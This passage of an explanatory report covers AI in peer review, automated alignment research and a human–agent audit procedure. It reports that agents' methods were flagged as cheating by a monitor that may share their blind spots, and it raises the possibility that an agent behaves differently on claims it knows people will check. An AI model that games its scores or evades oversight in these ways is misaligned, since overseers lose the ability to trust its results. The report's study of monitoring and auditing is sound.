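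Author's advantage from aiming for acceptance = α + β*y*

Reviewer's advantage from proxy assessment = γ + κ*x*

If β is positive, work designed for acceptance becomes more advantageous as proxy reviewing spreads. If κ is positive, reviewers have more reason to take shortcuts as such work becomes common, for example because it increases their workload. The more advantageous choice gradually spreads.

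With the invented values α = −2, β = 5, γ = −3 and κ = 5, authors gain from aiming for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews use proxy assessment, and reviewers gain from proxy assessment once more than 60% of authors aim for acceptance. If 70% of authors aim for acceptance and 50% of reviews use proxy assessment at the start (*x* = 0.7, *y* = 0.5), both advantages are +0.5, and both practices spread until they take over. If the starting shares are 50% and 30% (*x* = 0.5, *y* = 0.3), both advantages are −0.5, and exploratory work and careful reviewing take over instead.

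The same rules can therefore lead to opposite outcomes, depending on where the community starts. A small reform may fail once shortcuts are established, because an author who changes alone is still judged by proxy reviewers, and a careful reviewer still has to do the extra work. Rewarding careful reviewers or auditing papers carefully could reverse the process. Even temporary support could have a lasting effect if it moved the community far enough.

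Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning rather than a forecast, and their numerical examples use illustrative values. The evidence they cite supports separate parts of the argument. For instance, Beel and colleagues tested an early AI research system and found incorrect or invented numbers in four of the seven papers it produced. This shows that a system can finish a paper without getting the results right, but showing that authors and reviewers are already making each other worse would require tracking both groups over time.

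### Do AI reviewers favor AI-written papers?

If AI reviewers preferred AI-written papers, authors would have another reason to let models do the writing. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), the largest direct test of this preference, covers more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. Reviewers who used AI appeared to be more lenient toward weak papers in general, which made them seem especially kind to papers written with AI before the researchers adjusted for paper quality.

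AI-assisted reviews that are lenient toward weak papers can appear to favor AI-assisted papers if more of those papers are weak. Suppose the reviews add one point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, whether or not AI helped write them. If 60% of AI-assisted papers are weak but only 30% of the others are, AI-assisted papers gain 0.6 points on average and the others gain 0.3.

This doesn't rule out self-preference in every setting. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for the rewritten papers more than Claude did. GPT reviewers may prefer GPT's style, or they may respond more to rewriting of any kind. Having Claude rewrite some of the papers would help separate the two explanations.

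Leniency varies widely between models. On the ICLR 2026 papers, a GPT reviewer gave an average score of 7.3 and a Claude reviewer 6.1, while people gave 4.3. At Agents4Science, the three AI reviewers' average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 out of 6. The newest models in Guo's study were harsher than people, but they were often harsh on good papers too. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of 20 award-winning papers that it didn't recognize.

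A harsher reviewer isn't necessarily better at telling good papers from bad ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested this by pairing weaker papers with stronger ones, as judged by citations, reviewers' scores or conference decisions. AI review systems made more comments on the weaker paper in 66% to 83% of pairs; guessing would give 50%. The systems respond to quality, but not reliably enough to judge individual papers.

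### When the evidence is correlated

Shared errors matter most when people must act on a conclusion before they can test it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Some developers hope AI agents will do much of this research, and plan to use the results to judge whether the next, more capable system is safe. The paper argues that this judgment could be badly wrong even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

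Their argument begins with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success and where human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a benchmark result implies about how a system will behave in real use. If people can't reliably recognize a good answer, training agents to win human approval will teach the agents to make mistakes that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any that people make, produce more research than people can check, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

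A second task is combining the evidence. Suppose someone gives a system even odds of being safe, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), or a 99.9% chance that the system is safe. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. Treating them as independent would then make the conclusion far too confident, even if each paper were accurate.

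In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research may not get that chance, because developers could release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. They consider two partial remedies. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check, but nobody can directly test whether the training carries over to the hard task. The other is to break a hard judgment into easier ones, but somebody still has to combine them correctly.

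### Alignment research with measurable outcomes

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) shows what agents can do when success is easier to measure. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small AI models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours.

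A separate program scored every trained model on three to five benchmarks and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third would therefore get zero, instead of the 40% an ordinary average would give. The program also rejected methods that damaged general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

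For all ten behaviors, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always improved behavior in longer conversations run by Petri, an automated testing tool. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Using several varied tests reduced this problem, which can also arise when work is revised for a single reviewer.

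The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviors the researchers made proposals for. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150 attempts. The highest of 150 noisy scores usually overstates how good a method is.

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and none of the 39 was among the methods that the researchers reported. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final decision on each suspected case, so the monitor and the agents could share blind spots. Chen and colleagues don't report testing the monitor on known cases of cheating, which would have given a detection rate.

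Some of the results support Bowkis and colleagues' concern about correlated research. For two of the behaviors, 98% and 95% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. The agents shared a literature survey and could read one another's results, which probably explains part of this. Counting those methods as hundreds of independent attempts would still greatly overestimate the evidence.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on Petri's tests, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. This time, though, Sonnet had used Petri to choose among its solutions, so the score is less convincing than one from a test Sonnet hadn't optimized for.

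The experiment doesn't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that benchmarks can measure. On such problems, a mistaken idea usually produces a low score, no matter who proposed it or how well they argued for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use. They add that new or rare kinds of bad behavior may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimize.

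## Dividing an audit between agents and people

Agents can check far more claims than people can, but they miss errors, raise false alarms and can't settle every question. One way to divide the work has four steps:

1. Programs run every mechanical check automatically.
2. Agents investigate the remaining questions and attach evidence to each finding.
3. People decide the disputed findings and the judgement questions, and recheck a random sample of what the agents passed.
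4. A named person signs off, and the record shows what that person examined.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, several of them small, and not from a test of the whole procedure.

### Start with the automatic checks

Mechanical checks come first because they take little effort to run, and nobody has to spend time on an error a program has already caught. They should run automatically, since an agent may skip an optional check.

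Authors can run these checks before anyone else sees the work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large software company what helped most with the growing load of code to review. The most popular answer, which about 27% put among their top two, was to expect authors to review their own changes first, by hand or with an AI tool.

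The main risk is that people will treat a clean result as proof that the work is sound. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who used a coding agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality, but people fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they were highly confident that their solution met the requirements.

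In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did at least one further check, but often one that couldn't have revealed the defect. For example, one program kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it.

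Confidence was therefore a poor warning sign. Time spent was a better one. People averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. An audit team could watch for very quick approvals. It could also require each check to come with a list of what it didn't cover, which Dissanayake and colleagues suggest but didn't test.

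A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it matters for audits, where people may see a long run of sound claims before an error. Mixing a few planted errors into their queue might keep them alert, and would also measure how many errors they catch.

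### Give people an agent that shows its evidence

In a study released in November 2026, *DiscoveryAgent*'s developers tested how much an audit agent helps people find errors. They started with a paper that an agent had written about an early stage of the protein-mutation project. They used language models to generate ways to misrepresent its results, then discarded errors that were obvious, duplicated or almost impossible to find in the time allowed. They planted the remaining 36 in the paper.

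Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour each to find errors in the paper. The developers randomly assigned four to work with only the paper and the code. The other four also had the trace and an audit agent they could question.

| | Paper and code only | With the trace and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
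| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (5%) | 14 of 33 (42%) |

The group without the agent found only one planted error between them. The difference is large, but with four people in each group and only one paper, one unusually good or bad reviewer could change the averages considerably.

The comparison group also couldn't use any AI tools, including chatbots and AI-enabled code editors. Its members didn't have the trace either, so we can't separate the benefit of the agent from the benefit of the trace. Researchers with their normal AI tools would probably have found more. The study also had no group in which an agent audited the paper without people, so we don't know how much the people contributed.

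Even with the agent, each person found only about a tenth of the planted errors, so a clean report after an hour of such auditing would be little evidence that the paper was sound. The group's precision could be higher than 42%, because some of the other 19 findings may have been real errors in the original paper.

In one session, a participant stopped a false alarm. The audit agent had reported a numerical inconsistency in the paper's statistics, and the participant objected, pointing to a figure that supported the paper. The agent then recognized that the two numbers measured different quantities and withdrew its finding. In another session, the agent found that the paper and the code differed on numerical precision. It could point to both the code and the research records as evidence, and the participant reported the error.

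An agent can also be wrong to withdraw a finding, because language models sometimes give in to a confident but mistaken objection. The audit record should therefore keep the original finding, the objection and the evidence that settled it.

Some software projects already require evidence from AI auditors. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* sets rules for anyone using AI to work on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. An assistant that finds a nontrivial bug must try to create a reproducer (a way to trigger the bug on demand) and must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must also report anything it couldn't test. According to the document, maintainers currently waste too much time on unverified reports.

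According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A failing input or two quoted lines should therefore be more useful evidence than a long, persuasive argument.

### Ask for a person's view before showing the agent's

People should settle findings that the author contests or that two auditors disagree about. They should also answer the judgement questions, either because agents can't yet answer them reliably or because people are entitled to set the standard. But a person who sees an agent's answer first may simply adopt it.

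*Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two kinds of mistake. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem that an automated aid didn't flag, as in the coding experiment. They make errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

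The experiment used a simulated AI system, and auditors may find wrong advice easier to reject because they can often check a finding against a file. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that an expert will notice when an agent is wrong.

An agent's findings can also influence where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with and without comments from GPT-4. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and focused mostly on the lines it had flagged. With its comments, they reported more minor issues than when they worked alone, but the number of serious issues they reported did not increase.

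Many of the 89% of issues that developers kept may have been real, so keeping them wasn't necessarily a mistake. It is more worrying that GPT-4's comments drew their attention away from the rest of the program. Current models would probably write better reviews, but developers might then feel even less need to look elsewhere. Baumann and colleagues say researchers still need to study whether human reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

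One remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It also helps preserve disagreement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The two groups were different people, so the critique may not explain the narrower spread. If it does, an editor who saw only the later scores would not know that one reader might have objected strongly.

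People may also notice things that the agent missed. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that reviewers in the AAAI-26 survey indicated that the AI reviews overlooked points people would probably have caught. According to Udell, 49.4% of reviewers and chairs agreed.

Having people answer every question first would remove most of the time savings, so it makes more sense to do this only for judgement questions and the random sample. When a finding is disputed, the person can read the evidence from both sides before seeing the agents' verdicts.

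An agent can then comment on what the person wrote. ICLR tried this in 2025, in a randomized trial by Thakkar and colleagues (2026) covering more than 20,000 reviews. According to *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a group of language models checked submitted reviews for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone. Reviewers received any suggestions privately and could ignore them. About 43% of the reviews received suggestions.

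*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a large randomized trial of AI feedback for reviewers. In the trial, 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer and more informative. Reviewers also took a more active part in discussions with authors. This is good evidence that AI feedback can improve how people write reviews, but it doesn't establish that the reviewers found more errors in the papers.

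Chen and colleagues separately surveyed 51 of the reviewers. Those who described their revisions had mostly added explanations or made comments clearer, and one reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". About 57% of respondents had made changes, roughly twice the share in the trial, so reviewers who were more interested in the feedback were probably more likely to respond. In an audit, an agent could similarly ask a person to name the file or line that supports a finding, without trying to change the verdict.

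### Recheck a sample of what passed

Agents that share a blind spot miss the same errors without disagreeing, so people need to recheck some of the claims the agents passed.

Suppose agents approve 1,000 claims, and people recheck a random 100 and find no errors. If a share *p* of the claims were wrong, the chance that all 100 were correct would be about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. When *p* is 3%, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, people can therefore rule out error rates above about 3%, but as many as 30 of the 1,000 claims could still be wrong.

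If a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 claims without an error, since the chance of finding none if the rate were 1% is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. In a batch of only 1,000, about 260 would be enough, because the sample covers a large part of the batch. The 370 sound items needed earlier to test a false-alarm rate came from a stricter calculation, which allows a 2.5% chance instead of 5%.

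These limits assume that the people rechecking the claims catch every error. If they caught only 39%, the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a clean sample would be much less reassuring. The table also shows how long the work would take at an assumed 15 minutes per claim:

| Claims rechecked, with no errors found | Highest likely error rate if people catch every error | Highest likely error rate if people catch 39% | Hours of work |
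|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 24% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 3% | 7.5% | 25 |
| 300 | 1% | 2.5% | 75 |

If people find an error, they should try to work out why the agents missed it. One error in a sample of 100 suggests that there are about ten in the whole batch, and the others may be of the same kind.

The sample must also be random, and a program should select it after the agents have finished. People who pick the claims themselves may choose the ones that are easiest to check, and an agent that knows which claims people will examine could treat them differently. A hundred claims from one paper also reveal little about the other papers in a batch, because errors tend to cluster.

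Random sampling gives a wrong footnote the same weight as a wrong headline result. People should therefore always check the most important claims, and use the random sample to estimate the error rate among the rest.

### Count the hours that false alarms take

People also need time to check the claims that agents flag. Suppose the agents pass 1,000 claims and flag another 100, of which 20 are wrong. If a person takes 15 minutes to check each claim, the flagged claims take 25 hours, including 20 hours on false alarms. The spot check of 100 claims brings the total to 50 hours. Checking all 1,100 claims by hand would take 275 hours, so the agents would save 225 hours of human work even with a precision of only 20%.

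Better precision or better evidence would save more time. In a separate study that Udell cites, experts confirmed 263 of 316 AI findings (83%). At that precision, 17 of the 100 flags would be false alarms, and checking them would take about four hours. If clear evidence instead let people settle each flag in five minutes, checking the original 80 false alarms would take less than seven hours.

The 15 minutes per finding is an assumption, and some findings take far longer to settle. Even at that rate, judging the 1,105 candidate findings from Udell's audits of 50 papers would take about 276 hours, or five and a half hours per paper, not counting the time to correct mistakes.

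In Newman and colleagues' survey, 28% of developers reported that AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time. Most believed that AI had made their own reviewing faster, but those who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. This comparison may understate any benefit of the tools, because developers with the most code to review may be the most likely to use them.

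Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore an auditor altogether. One developer told Newman and colleagues that the first versions of a review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. A team can spot this problem by tracking how many findings get no response. In the survey, 45% of developers reported that authors did not engage with AI comments at least half the time.

A second agent can try to refute each finding before a person sees it. In *Veritas*, this step removed most of the findings. But the second agent may also discard real errors, so the random sample should include some discarded findings as well as claims that nobody flagged.

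### Record who signs off and what they checked

Projects disagree about whether a person must approve AI-written work. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, which produces a version of Linux, require human review of every proposed change. The software company StrongDM instead tells its agents that people must not review the code.

Under the Linux kernel's rules, the person who submits a change is fully responsible for it and must review all the AI-generated code. They must also add a "Signed-off-by" tag, which certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. An AI agent may not add the tag. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the rules arrived with Linux 7.0, after maintainers agreed at a 2025 meeting that human accountability was not negotiable.

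A rule like this makes clear who is responsible for a mistake, but it can't ensure that the person understood what they approved. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had the final say over their code and still handed over defective programs. Those who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but it seems sensible to choose someone who can recognize the likely errors to approve the work.

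Naming that person in advance may also make them more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the tendency to rely too much on automated advice seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Accountability won't help much, though, if the person has no time to examine the evidence. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried at least half the time that their review was insufficient after relying on AI. They had found useful strategies for most of the problems with AI review, but not for over-reliance.

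Responsibility for individual findings can be unclear too. One developer avoided running AI reviews on colleagues' code because doing so would mean taking responsibility for verifying everything the AI reported. A team should decide beforehand who will investigate the findings, or each person may assume someone else has done it.

A useful sign-off record would include:

- the checks that ran, the version of each model, and anything the auditors could not verify
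- each finding, its evidence, and the reason a person accepted or rejected it
- the claims that people rechecked themselves, and how they chose them
- the name of the person who approved each part of the work

Different people can approve different parts. A statistician might sign for the analysis, while an editor signs for the decision to publish. If the record lists no claims that the signer examined, a later reader can see that the approval relied entirely on the agents' work.
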